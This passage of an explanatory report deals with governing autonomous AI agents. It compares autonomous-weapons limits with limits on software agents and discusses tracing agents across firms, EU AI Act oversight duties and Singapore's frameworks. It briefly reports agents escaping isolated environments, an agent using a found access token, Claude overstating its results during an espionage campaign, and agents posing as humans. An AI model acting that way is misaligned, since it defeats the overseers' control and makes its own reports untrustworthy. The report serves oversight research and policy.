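The legal argument rests partly on when an attack begins. The ICRC holds that each strike is an attack that starts when someone activates the weapon, because that is the last moment a person can judge it. It notes that others disagree. Baum and colleagues reach a similar view about software agents through a different argument. They hold that the person who sets an agent's limits must answer for harm of the kind those limits were meant to prevent, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular case. Answering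 for the harm means explaining and justifying the limits, and doesn't always mean deserving blame.

### What the Red Cross proposes

In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC proposes banning some autonomous weapons and limiting the use of all others. The ban would cover weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and weapons that target people directly. The limits would cover the types of target, the duration, geographical scope and scale of use, and the situations in which forces may use the weapons.

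The ICRC would allow these other weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians are present. People would have to supervise them and be able to intervene and switch them off in time. Where necessary, the weapons would have to destroy or disable themselves. This last safeguard matters most when communications fail, because it doesn't need a command from an operator.

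The limits depend on each other. A small area offers little protection if the weapon stays active for a month, since civilians will eventually pass through, and even a short duration does little to help if the weapon can make hundreds of strikes in a few minutes.

### The text from the UN talks

Governments have discussed such limits for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. An expert group worked on a draft between 2024 and 2026. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), said that states should limit what types of target a weapon can engage autonomously, where and for how long it can operate, and how many engagements it can undertake. It also said that states should confine the weapon to a defined perimeter, ensure that they can deactivate it in time or that it can disable itself, and prevent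 it from significantly changing its mission without human intervention.

The draft gave no figures for these limits. A commander could comply with a perimeter of one kilometre or of a hundred, as long as the effects stayed predictable and lawful. A single figure would be hard to choose, because a missile defence on a warship at sea and a drone over farmland need different limits. But without figures, two armies could follow the same text and disagree widely about how long a weapon may search on its own.

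The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) pointed out that, by July 2026, the draft no longer restricted the weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. The ICRC asked for that restriction to be restored and for a ban on weapons triggered by the presence of a person. It still considered the draft a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty.

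The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Its chair called the result "monumental" at a meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate said it fell well below expectations because a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. In another United Nations transcript, the chair explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have.

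### The November 2026 review conference

The treaty's members met in Geneva in November and gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an instrument. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, and will decide only after those two years whether the instrument should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

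The conference works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority supported a proposal early in the week to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two on Saturday morning, the text referred only to negotiating an "instrument", including prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Løvold openly criticises the result, but JURIST's account of the outcome agrees on the main points.

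Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

### The case for and against binding rules

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. During the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the campaign's worldwide list has 130 countries in favour and about a dozen opposed, including the United States, Israel and Russia.

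The opponents mainly argue that existing law is enough. Russia told the September meeting that the laws of war already apply fully to these weapons, that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that states should choose their own forms of human control. It also said the weapons could reduce harm. The United States preferred voluntary norms. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that references to human control should not be read as requiring constant direct control, and that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument. China supported further work under a mandate that all members could accept.

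The ICRC accepts much of the first argument, agreeing that the laws of war already prohibit some of these weapons and strictly limit the rest. A commander who activates a weapon without being able to anticipate its effects is already breaking the law. New rules would mainly turn a general duty into specific limits that engineers can build in and other states can compare with their own. But the ICRC also asks states to accept a ban on targeting people directly, which goes beyond what existing law clearly requires.

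Supporters also argue that new rules should close gaps in accountability, as the expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained in an interview reported by ThePrint. The ICRC responds to the claim that such weapons reduce harm by arguing that the most technologically advanced recent wars have not gone better for civilians. That is a fair objection to a general promise of precision, but those wars involved many kinds of weapon, so their outcomes can't establish what a tightly limited autonomous weapon would do.

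States set a precedent for acting early in 1995, when they banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them widely. They banned anti-personnel mines only after the mines had killed and injured people for decades. Autonomous weapons are already in use, so the laser precedent applies best to the kinds that are still rare, such as those that target people.

### What carries over to software agents

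The kitchen company can set similar limits for its purchasing agent:

| Limit | Driverless car | Autonomous weapon | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Approved streets | A defined perimeter | A list of services, accounts and recipients |
| Duration | Approved hours and conditions | A maximum time active | Permissions that expire |
| Scale | Number of cars in service | Number of strikes | Caps on actions and spending |
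| If contact fails | Pull over and park | Deactivate or self-destruct | Lose access and stop |

A limit on duration protects less when a system works very fast. A car can travel only so far in an hour, and a weapon can't make more strikes than its munitions allow. But an agent deleting 466 files a second, the rate alleged in the incident described earlier, could delete about 1.7 million in an hour. The company therefore needs a run-time budget as well as an expiry time. A budget of 6,000 tool calls would cover an ordinary night of 4,800, but it would also allow hundreds of bad orders. A separate limit of 20 orders a night would be a much better safeguard.

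Budgets can also prevent some of the gradual harms that worry Baum and colleagues. An agent that must stop after forwarding a manuscript twice cannot circulate it to half a dozen people. But someone first has to think of counting forwarded manuscripts. The group leader in their example discovers the problem with student meetings only by reading the week's record and can then set a limit for the following week.

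Limits on place are the hardest to carry over, because software has no natural boundary. A car has to drive from its depot to the edge of its permitted area, so the company can watch it approach. An agent allowed to send email can write to anyone with an address, and it can reach a supplier in Hyderabad as quickly as one next door. Even a short list of approved recipients does not control what the agent sends them, as in Hossain and colleagues' case, where invoice rows went to an approved auditor.

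The company also has to decide what "region" means. It could restrict the agent to servers in Europe, data stored in Europe or suppliers based in Europe. With only the server restriction, an agent running in Dublin could still sign a contract in Brazil. For purchasing, a limit on suppliers' countries would probably matter most, since it determines which languages the buyer must read and which cancellation terms apply.

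Agents can also get past software boundaries. Baum and colleagues recommend isolated environments and network limits that hold regardless of what the model is inclined to do. But OpenAI's agents escaped from such environments in July 2026. A company should therefore test its boundaries by trying to get past them, and not assume that an agent will stay inside because it always has.

Lost contact is easier to handle in software than in war. A weapon that loses its link can still strike, whereas an agent that loses its network connection usually loses access to the ordering system too. The danger is that an agent can still reach suppliers after its overseers lose contact with it. The company can give the agent permissions that expire every ten minutes unless its monitoring system renews them. If that system fails, the agent loses access within ten minutes, even if nobody sends a stop command.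 The company still has to plan for half-finished jobs, as it does with a stop button.

Changing conditions are a problem for purchasing too. A buyer who approves an order for steel at noon knows the current price and stock level, but both may have changed by midnight. The approval could lapse after a fixed number of hours, or sooner if the price rises by more than 5% or a delivery arrives, just as a driverless car's permission to drive could be withdrawn during a power cut.

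Agents can also overwhelm their supervisors, as Waymo's cars did. Suppose a company runs 300 agents, and each asks a person for help once in an eight-hour day, for five minutes. Four people can manage this, because the requests add up to 25 hours of work. If a shared database fails and all 300 agents ask at once, the same four people need more than six hours to answer them. A company that relies on escalation should stop agents from starting new work when the queue of requests passes a set limit. It should also group identical requests, so that one answer about the database serves all 300 agents.

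Companies, unlike commanders, can replay last month's work in a test environment under new limits to see which harmful actions the limits would have stopped and how much legitimate work they would have blocked. Baum and colleagues suggest testing draft limits this way before an agent starts. They conclude that an organisation should postpone using a high-risk agent until effective limits are possible. The kitchen company might only need to postpone letting its agent sign contracts, and could let it go on drafting them.

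## Tracing an agent across companies and countries

A hotel manager in Nairobi asks a German kitchen company's AI sales agent to reserve an oven but not to ship it until the hotel has checked its gas fitting. Twenty minutes later the agent books space for the oven on a ship to Mombasa, and the hotel receives an oven it can't connect.

Three businesses besides the hotel and the kitchen company took part in this order, and each party holds part of the evidence. The agent used a model from a developer in the United States, ran on a cloud host's servers in Ireland and booked the shipping through a tool from a freight firm in Singapore.

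| Party | What it typically records | What it typically can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel manager, Kenya | The conversation and the booking confirmation | The agent's tool calls |
| Kitchen company, Germany | Messages, tool calls and their results, if it keeps full logs | The model's internal computations, and what the freight firm's software did |
| Model developer, United States | The text of each request and reply, for as long as it keeps them | Which requests belong to the same order, and whether the oven shipped |
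| Freight firm, Singapore | The booking, its time and the access token used | The instruction to wait, and whether a person or an agent made the booking |
| Cloud host, Ireland | Which machines ran, when, and how much data they sent | Usually, what the data contained |

The model may have ignored the instruction to wait, the harness may have dropped it when summarising the conversation, or the freight tool may have treated a reservation as a firm booking. To tell which happened, an investigator needs the exact text the model read before it made the booking, and the freight firm's record of what it received. If the kitchen company saved only the agent's final messages, the developer may have the only copy of that text, and may already have deleted it. If each of the five parties independently has a 90% chance of still holding a usable record, the chance that all five do is only 59%.

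Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem and argue that agents widen the existing gaps in what model developers, product builders and deployers know. They also argue that requiring developers to disclose information is not enough to solve the problem. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, add that most organisations can't say what their AI systems can access, who is responsible when one causes harm, or whether governing a system in one country creates liability in another.

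### The missing link between requests

The American developer may be unable to reconstruct the order, even though every decision passed through its model. In its study of agents' autonomy, Anthropic said it had no reliable way to link separate API requests into one agent session.

An API treats each request as independent, but a single request can contain much of an agent's history, which gives the developer some context. The agent becomes harder to trace when the harness replaces old text with a summary, when the agent starts other agents with fresh instructions, or when a company uses the same access key for hundreds of agents.

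Matching records by time is a poor substitute for a shared order number. The kitchen company's ten agents make 6,000 tool calls an hour, or 100 a minute. If the freight firm recorded the booking to the nearest minute, about 100 of those calls could match it, as could calls from the thousands of other companies the developer serves. If every party had recorded the same order number, each could find its part of the transaction with one search.

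A developer that can't link an agent's requests can also detect less. If an agent makes ten payments of €2,000 to the same new supplier, each may look ordinary, but the €20,000 total would be worth questioning. If the developer sees them as ten unrelated requests, it can't add them up. Anthropic wants AI companies to work together on ways to link requests while protecting privacy. Customers could attach a run number to each request, which would help with honest mistakes, but someone hiding an operation could change the number every time.

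### What Anthropic saw of an espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described how attackers had used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the work. The attackers succeeded in a few cases.

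Each target could see only what happened on its own systems, and had no obvious way to connect it with what happened at the other 29. Anthropic could see the accounts behind the whole campaign. After detecting the campaign in mid-September, the company spent ten days working out its extent, banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

Anthropic's view was incomplete too. Claude sometimes overstated what it had achieved, so confirming the damage required evidence from the targets. The attackers used Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, but it might have had more trouble piecing together the same campaign from separate API requests. If the attackers had divided their targets evenly among three developers' models, each developer would have seen ten of the 30 targets.

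Security researchers complained that the public report contained no technical indicators that other organisations could use to check their own systems. A developer that detects a campaign can help the targets it knows about, but other organisations need indicators they can search for.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Many current proposals go back to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, who define visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They assess agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to increase it.

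An agent identifier links an agent's actions to the agent and to whoever is responsible for it. In the oven case, the identifier could name the kitchen company, the model and the particular run. The agent would give it to the freight firm with a digital signature. By checking the signature, the firm could confirm that the kitchen company had issued the identifier and that nobody had altered it. The firm would store the identifier with the booking. When the hotel complained, the firm could send the identifier to the kitchen company, which would use it to find the right run among thousands.

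Many agents have no identity of their own. *Back to the Future*, published in August 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes people giving agents the passwords to their personal accounts. The service the agent logs in to then records its actions under the person's name, even if the person knew nothing about them. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it.

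An identifier shows who acted but not whether they had permission. Permission usually comes from an access token, and many of today's tokens work for anyone who has a copy. NIST recommends short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, and describes a method in which the agent must also prove that it holds a matching secret key. With this method, an agent that found a token in a file, as the PocketOS agent did, could not use it without the key. If the sales agent's token had allowed it to reserve shipping but not confirm it, the oven would not have left Germany.

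Permissions also have to carry over when one agent hands work to another, such as when the freight firm's agent hires another agent to arrange a lorry in Mombasa. NIST describes emerging standards for passing permissions from one agent to the next and narrowing them at each step. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a model that records every handover separately, in a form others can verify. They note that a widely used protocol for communication between agents lets each agent publish a card listing what it can do and how to authenticate with it, but provides no such record of who delegated what.

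Chan and colleagues propose real-time monitoring to catch problems during a run, and parties other than the developer and deployer can take part. The freight firm can't see the instruction to wait, but it can notice that one agent has booked 40 ovens to the same address in an hour. If the agent has an identifier, the firm can pause it without blocking the kitchen company's other orders.

Activity logs help after the event. Kotz reports that two industry coalitions told NIST that organisations must be able to reconstruct events and to distinguish what a person intended from what an agent did. For the oven, that means keeping the manager's own words as well as the agent's booking request, because a log containing only "shipping approved" would hide the mistake.

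Logs also need protection against later changes. One method gives each entry a short code computed from its contents and the code of the entry before it. Changing an old entry changes every later code, so an outsider who holds a copy of the latest code can detect the tampering. This method can't reveal an action that the company never logged, but the freight firm's record might show it.

Identifiers and logs can still be misleading. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and others, warns that an attacker who controls an agent can use it to approve payments or alter contracts while its actions look legitimate in the audit log. The guidance also recommends giving agents narrow privileges, which limits what a hijacked agent can do.

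### Shared infrastructure and registers of agents

Companies that have never dealt with each other need a common way to check an identifier. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also by Chan and colleagues, proposes shared systems and protocols outside the agents, and compares them to the ones that let a browser check a website it has never visited. They would help attribute actions to agents and the people behind them, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. For example, a certificate could show the freight firm that an agent had passed a particular test, a separate channel could keep agents' traffic apart from people's, and a shared reporting system could collect incidents from several companies.

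A register links an identifier to somebody who can act on it. An entry might give the agent's owner, permissions and emergency contact, and whether the owner has withdrawn it. The freight firm would check the entry before accepting a booking and again if something went wrong. It would have to check often, because a withdrawn agent could keep booking for almost 24 hours if the firm consulted the register only once a day.

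Registers of agents within a single company are becoming available, and NIST says many technology vendors are building them. Registers shared between organisations are much less developed. In August 2026, US intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government did not yet have a unified system for establishing AI agents' identities across its agencies (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). A register covering Kenya, Germany and Singapore would also need agreement on who runs it and whose complaints its operator must answer.

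A register needs informative entries, but developers have been slow to publish details about their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with developers. It found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four had a safety document written specifically for the agent. Most did not identify themselves as AI to people or websites by default, and some were designed to pass as human visitors.

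A deployer can't use test results it hasn't seen, and a freight firm can't record the identity of an agent that poses as a person. The index describes agents as they were at the end of 2025, and developers may have run tests they did not publish.

### How far NIST has got

NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Earlier that month it had published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposed a demonstration project and asked for comments. The project would use commercial products to build working examples of how companies can identify agents, delegate authority to them, log their actions and track where their prompts and data came from.

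Booth and colleagues left basic questions open: what information an agent's identity should contain, whether that identity should last for one task or longer, and how an agent can prove its authority to take a particular action. They also asked how to set narrow permissions when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do.

NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November conference talk. The listing still described the demonstration project as planned. The law firm Pillsbury reported that NIST also arranged listening sessions with the finance, health care and education sectors. In September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. In October, it continued its series on agent identity with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*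 (Booth, 2026).

This work would help the kitchen company more than the freight firm. The planned project covers agents that companies manage inside their own systems, such as those that assist staff, analyse security data or write software. Starting there is sensible, because the tools already exist and the company can enforce the rules. The project leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work, so the hardest part of the oven case, a booking from an unknown company's agent, remains unsolved.

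Other standards bodies are working on other parts of the problem. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) lists at least eight organisations and finds less direct duplication than one might expect. That is encouraging, though a company will need the parts to work together. The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members build identity systems, told NIST that people and agents expect finer detail from identity infrastructure than organisations have so far put in place.

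### Harms that no participant can see alone

Some problems would not show up even if every company kept complete records. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) explains why by grouping deployments according to how much governance their agents share. The Gradient Institute prepared this framework for the Australian government.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. When the kitchen company's sales agent passes an order to its purchasing agent, for example, the company can read both logs and stop both agents. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules. A freight marketplace could require every member to use identifiers and keep logs for a year. But no member can stop another's agents, and members may have reasons to hide their mistakes. In open environments, agents meet through public infrastructure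 with no central authority. Any governance comes from several independent bodies, and failures can appear across a whole population of agents.

If a model update caused agents to duplicate one order in 1,000, when the normal rate is one in 10,000, few of the companies using the model would notice. If a thousand companies each placed 100 orders, about 905 would see no duplicates, about 90 would see one, and perhaps five would see more than one. Hardly any of them would suspect the model. Someone who could check all 100,000 orders would find about 100 duplicates instead of the expected ten.

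Population-level oversight means somebody does this counting. The developer could do this if it were able to link requests to orders, and the freight firm could do it for bookings made through its tool. If the companies used several models and tools, they would have to report duplicates to a shared body. That body would need only the number of orders, the number of duplicates and the model version, not anyone's conversations.

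Reid and colleagues also consider more serious failures, such as populations of agents that copy themselves, take over shared infrastructure or acquire abilities that no single agent has. Counting duplicates would not detect these failures. Reid and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the evidence about how agents fail together. For each risk, they identify who could act, or describe the gap if nobody can, but they do not recommend policies. The framework is most useful to a company for recognising problems it can't solve by improving its own controls.

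### Privacy and the concentration of data

To make an agent traceable, the kitchen company could keep the full conversation while the other parties keep only the identifier, the time and their own part of the transaction. If something goes wrong, they can ask for the relevant passage. This is better than giving all five parties the full record, which would be simplest but would also give them the hotel's address, its finances and anything else the manager mentioned. Five copies are also harder to protect than one.

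An identifier can also be used to track people. If the manager's agent used the same one with a freight firm, a bank and a clinic, those businesses could combine their records. The agent could instead use a different identifier with each business, and only the issuer would know that they all belonged to the same agent. This would protect the manager from the businesses, but it would give the issuer more power and make it a more attractive target for thieves.

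Chan and colleagues discussed this concentration of power in 2024. In the espionage case, Anthropic could connect 30 targets because it could see activity across accounts, but the same access could also reveal a great deal about its customers' ordinary business. A developer that competes with some of its customers would be tempted to use that information. Splitting records among several organisations reduces that risk but makes it harder to notice a pattern that spans their records.

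Tracing an ordinary mistake like the oven doesn't require collecting records centrally, because a common identifier lets each party look up its own. Central monitoring is most justified for attacks and faults that affect many organisations at once, and even then the monitors can often work with counts or technical indicators. Reading full conversations should require a specific reason and a record of who read them. Kurtz and Krawiecka also argue that EU, US and Chinese rules conflict irreconcilably, so a company may be unable to use a single system to manage agents' identities everywhere.

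### The cost to small firms

Storage costs little. If the model reads 400 kilobytes of text at each of 4,800 tool calls, saving all of it takes about 1.9 gigabytes a night. Paying staff to set permissions, replace old credentials, answer queries from other companies and decide what to delete costs more. A family business with two office workers could hardly work through the 37 sub-categories in Kurtz and Krawiecka's list of identity risks.

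Small firms will mostly rent agents, so providers could build in identifiers and logs, spreading the cost over many customers. Requirements could also depend on what the agent can do. An agent that only drafts letters may need little more than an ordinary log, while one that pays suppliers should have its own identifier and a named owner.

Large platforms might accept only agents with expensive certificates, which would shut out small competitors. A cheap basic identifier that shows only who is responsible for an agent would avoid much of this problem. Platforms could then require further tests when an agent requests access to payments or sensitive data.

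### Agents with no developer in the path

Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer. If the kitchen company did this, the developer and the cloud host would drop out of the table, along with their records. No one outside the company would have a copy of what the model read, and no developer could notice an attack on 30 organisations or switch off an account.

NIST notes that local agents are hard to include in a central register and that people often run them under their own user accounts, so the agents can act with the person's full access and under that person's name. It recommends running local agents in an environment that limits what they can reach. Someone who wants to avoid oversight can choose not to do this, even if careful companies do.

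Such an agent still needs other people's services to do much, such as the freight firm to ship an oven or a bank to move money. Those businesses can ask for an identifier even if no developer is involved. They can also limit what they accept from agents without an identifier, such as by allowing price enquiries but not bookings.

This works only if the services can recognise an agent. NIST says that businesses that deal with the public may struggle to tell an agent from a person, especially when a user has given the agent their password, and that work on credentials that tie an agent to its user is at an early stage. A freight firm that wanted to exclude every disguised agent would have to make its human customers prove they are human, so the hotel manager in Nairobi would face an identity check even if she ordered an oven without using an agent.

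## What laws and official frameworks require, and how far they reach

The kitchen company's purchasing agent can sign contracts in ten countries in one night, but it probably falls outside the strictest part of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on what people use it for, and much less on how long it runs, what tools it has or how many countries it reaches. Even for high-risk systems, the main duties don't begin until December 2027.

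Elsewhere, most rules are voluntary or cover only developers of the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most efforts to manage the risks of general-purpose AI were still voluntary. Twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law.

### Which agents the AI Act treats as high-risk

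Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but that most of its duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws already regulate. It is also high-risk if its intended use falls in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education or the administration of justice. The list doesn't cover buying hinges, but it does cover hiring, so if the kitchen company used an agent to rank applicants for factory jobs, that agent would normally be high-risk.

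As a result, an agent that only ranks applicants for a manager faces duties on oversight and record-keeping, while one that can spend €50,000 a day does not. This is partly reasonable, because the company can protect its own money and a wrongly rejected applicant has little power to object. But a purchasing agent can also harm outsiders, such as a small supplier that starts making motors for an order the company then cancels.

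The Act also places duties on the developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that could pose large-scale risks to the EU. These duties apply whatever an agent's purpose, but they fall on the model's developer, not the company that deploys the agent.

### Why the main duties start in December 2027

The duties for systems in the Annex III areas were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. The new date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that both dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* presents the delay as part of an effort to simplify the rules.

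According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), until late 2027 companies will settle by contract, if at all, whether a person can effectively intervene in what an AI system does. A kitchen company that uses an AI hiring agent, for example, could require the agent's maker to provide a working pause button and keep full logs for a year. Job applicants aren't party to that contract, so they can't demand anything under it.

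A revised EU directive on product liability fills some of the gap. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It requires companies to disclose evidence in some cases, and courts can presume that a product was defective or caused the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The company can then try to show otherwise. But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so it would not help the hotel in Nairobi that received an oven it couldn't connect.

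### Whether an overnight agent can satisfy Article 14

Article 14, in the European Commission's amended text, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
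- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

Suppose the kitchen company's hiring agent works from 10 pm to 6 am, while the hiring manager is asleep. It reads applications, checks qualifications against a public register, books skills tests with an outside firm and emails rejections. It makes one decision a minute, or 480 by morning.

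Article 14 does not clearly rule this out. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reads it as requiring that a person be able to override the system, but not that the person be present, so the manager could be on call. If an alarm goes off and the manager takes 20 minutes to wake up and stop the agent, the agent makes 20 more decisions. If no alarm goes off, it makes all 480 before the manager has a chance to override any of them. The manager can reverse a rejection with a second email, but by then the applicant may have taken another job.

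The company could do much better by having the agent rank applicants overnight but hold every email until the manager arrives. The manager could then override any of the 480 decisions before it took effect. But reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take four hours, and a tired manager might start approving them in bulk.

Limits set in advance would reduce that work. The company might let the agent reject an applicant only for lacking a certificate that the job legally requires, and leave every other rejection to a person. Baum and colleagues argue that such limits are compatible with Article 14, and match their recommendations to the abilities it lists. They also argue that if watching and intervening are not effective enough on their own, Article 14 obliges makers to design agents that support advance limits. This leaves open who should write the limits, since the maker knows what the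 software can enforce but only the kitchen company knows which certificates its welders need.

The stop requirement in Article 14 is harder to apply when an agent uses outside services. If the manager stops the agent at 2 am, it may already have booked 60 tests, and the testing firm may have passed the applicants' details to its examiners. Article 14 requires the system to stop in a safe state, but does not define where the system ends when an agent uses another company's services. If a safe state includes cancelling the bookings, the kitchen company needs the testing firm's cooperation. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries when a company starts using it and that its risks stay fairly stable. Both assumptions are less reliable for an agent that can pick up new tools or delegate work to other agents during the night.

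An overnight agent can probably satisfy Article 14 if its consequential actions wait for a person or are easy to reverse, and if an alarm reaches someone competent in time. It probably can't if those actions take effect at once and nobody looks until morning. Courts have not been able to rule on this because the duty does not apply yet.

Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising people by their faces from a distance. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes controls on the data a system can reach from controls on what it may do at the moment it acts. The two-person rule controls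 what may be done at that moment. Lawmakers could write similar rules for making large payments or deleting records, but Article 14 contains none.

### What deployers must watch, keep and report

Under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the maker's instructions and tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

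Article 26 does not set a minimum number of overseers. The company could appoint one trained manager with an hour to spare, who could check only a few per cent of a night's tool calls. Whether that would be enough depends partly on the maker's instructions, and a maker that wants its product to look cheap to run has a reason to require little oversight.

The deployer must keep the system's logs for at least six months, but only those under its control, which would exclude the testing firm's records. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can meet part of the duty to record and still fail to support oversight. An entry reading "applicant 214 rejected, 02:13" shows what happened. To judge whether anyone could have prevented it, an investigator also needs to know which rule the agent applied, whether it alerted the manager, and whether the manager could still have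 stopped the email.

The most useful duty for stopping harm is the duty to suspend use. A deployer that has reason to think a system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, must stop using it and inform the maker or distributor and the authorities.

Reporting is slower, since Article 73 gives the maker up to 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities in the member state where it happened, starting when the maker or, where applicable, the deployer learns of it. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The maker can send an incomplete report first. It must investigate the incident and tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

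If everyone took the full time allowed in an ordinary case, 22 days would pass between discovery and official action, and a hiring agent that kept running would make another 10,560 decisions. The report can help authorities protect other companies' applicants, but the kitchen company's own applicants depend on somebody noticing the problem and suspending the agent. If the agent wrongly rejected one applicant in 50, about ten people a night would lose a chance at a job, and each rejection could look like an ordinary misjudgement.

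Article 73 will probably have little effect before December 2027, because the EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. That duty already applies, but a harmful hiring decision is unlikely to be serious enough to trigger it.

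### How far the AI Act reaches, and who enforces it

A company can't avoid the Act just by running its agent abroad. Article 2 covers makers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. Recital 22, which explains the rule's purpose, gives the example of an EU company that hires a firm outside the EU to do work with a high-risk system and receives the results. If the kitchen company paid a recruitment firm in India to rank applicants for its German factory with such a system, the Indian firm would have duties under the Act.

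The Act protects people outside the EU less. The kitchen company is a deployer in the EU wherever its customers are, but the Act covers affected people only if they are in the EU. Article 73 also requires incidents to be reported to the member state where they happened. If a high-risk agent run from Germany harmed someone in Nairobi, the incident might not count as having happened in any member state, and it is unclear which EU authority, if any, the maker would have to tell.

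In the EU, the authority responsible for an AI system depends partly on who built the system and its underlying model. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office now has sole responsibility for systems built on general-purpose models when the same company or corporate group made both the model and the system. It also oversees AI within very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. CADE lists exceptions to the AI Office's sole responsibility, including regulated products, certain high-risk systems in the Annex III areas and the administration of justice.

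The AI Office would normally supervise a coding agent sold by the developer of the underlying model, while a national authority would supervise a similar agent that a small firm built on the same model. When one company makes both the model and the product, a single body can therefore see both, but someone with a complaint may not know who made either. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that complaints to the AI Office must name the country where the incident occurred, and that the office may pass them to a national authority. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this division of authority could delay intervention, and that governments struggle to pay for the expertise needed to supervise agents.

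### Singapore's approach of earned autonomy

The January 2026 framework from Singapore's IMDA deals directly with agents. It advises organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, make people meaningfully accountable for it, apply technical controls, and prepare users to take responsibility. Because it addresses an agent's tools and autonomy, it applies to the purchasing agent as well as the hiring agent. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do.

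Principle 10 of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, the work of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, adds that people should make the decisions at chosen points and that an agent should earn more autonomy by demonstrating reliability. Like the framework, the consensus has no legal force.

Earning autonomy takes longer than it may seem. Suppose the kitchen company reviews every order before it goes out and finds no serious errors in n orders. If the agent's true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be

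(1 − p)^n

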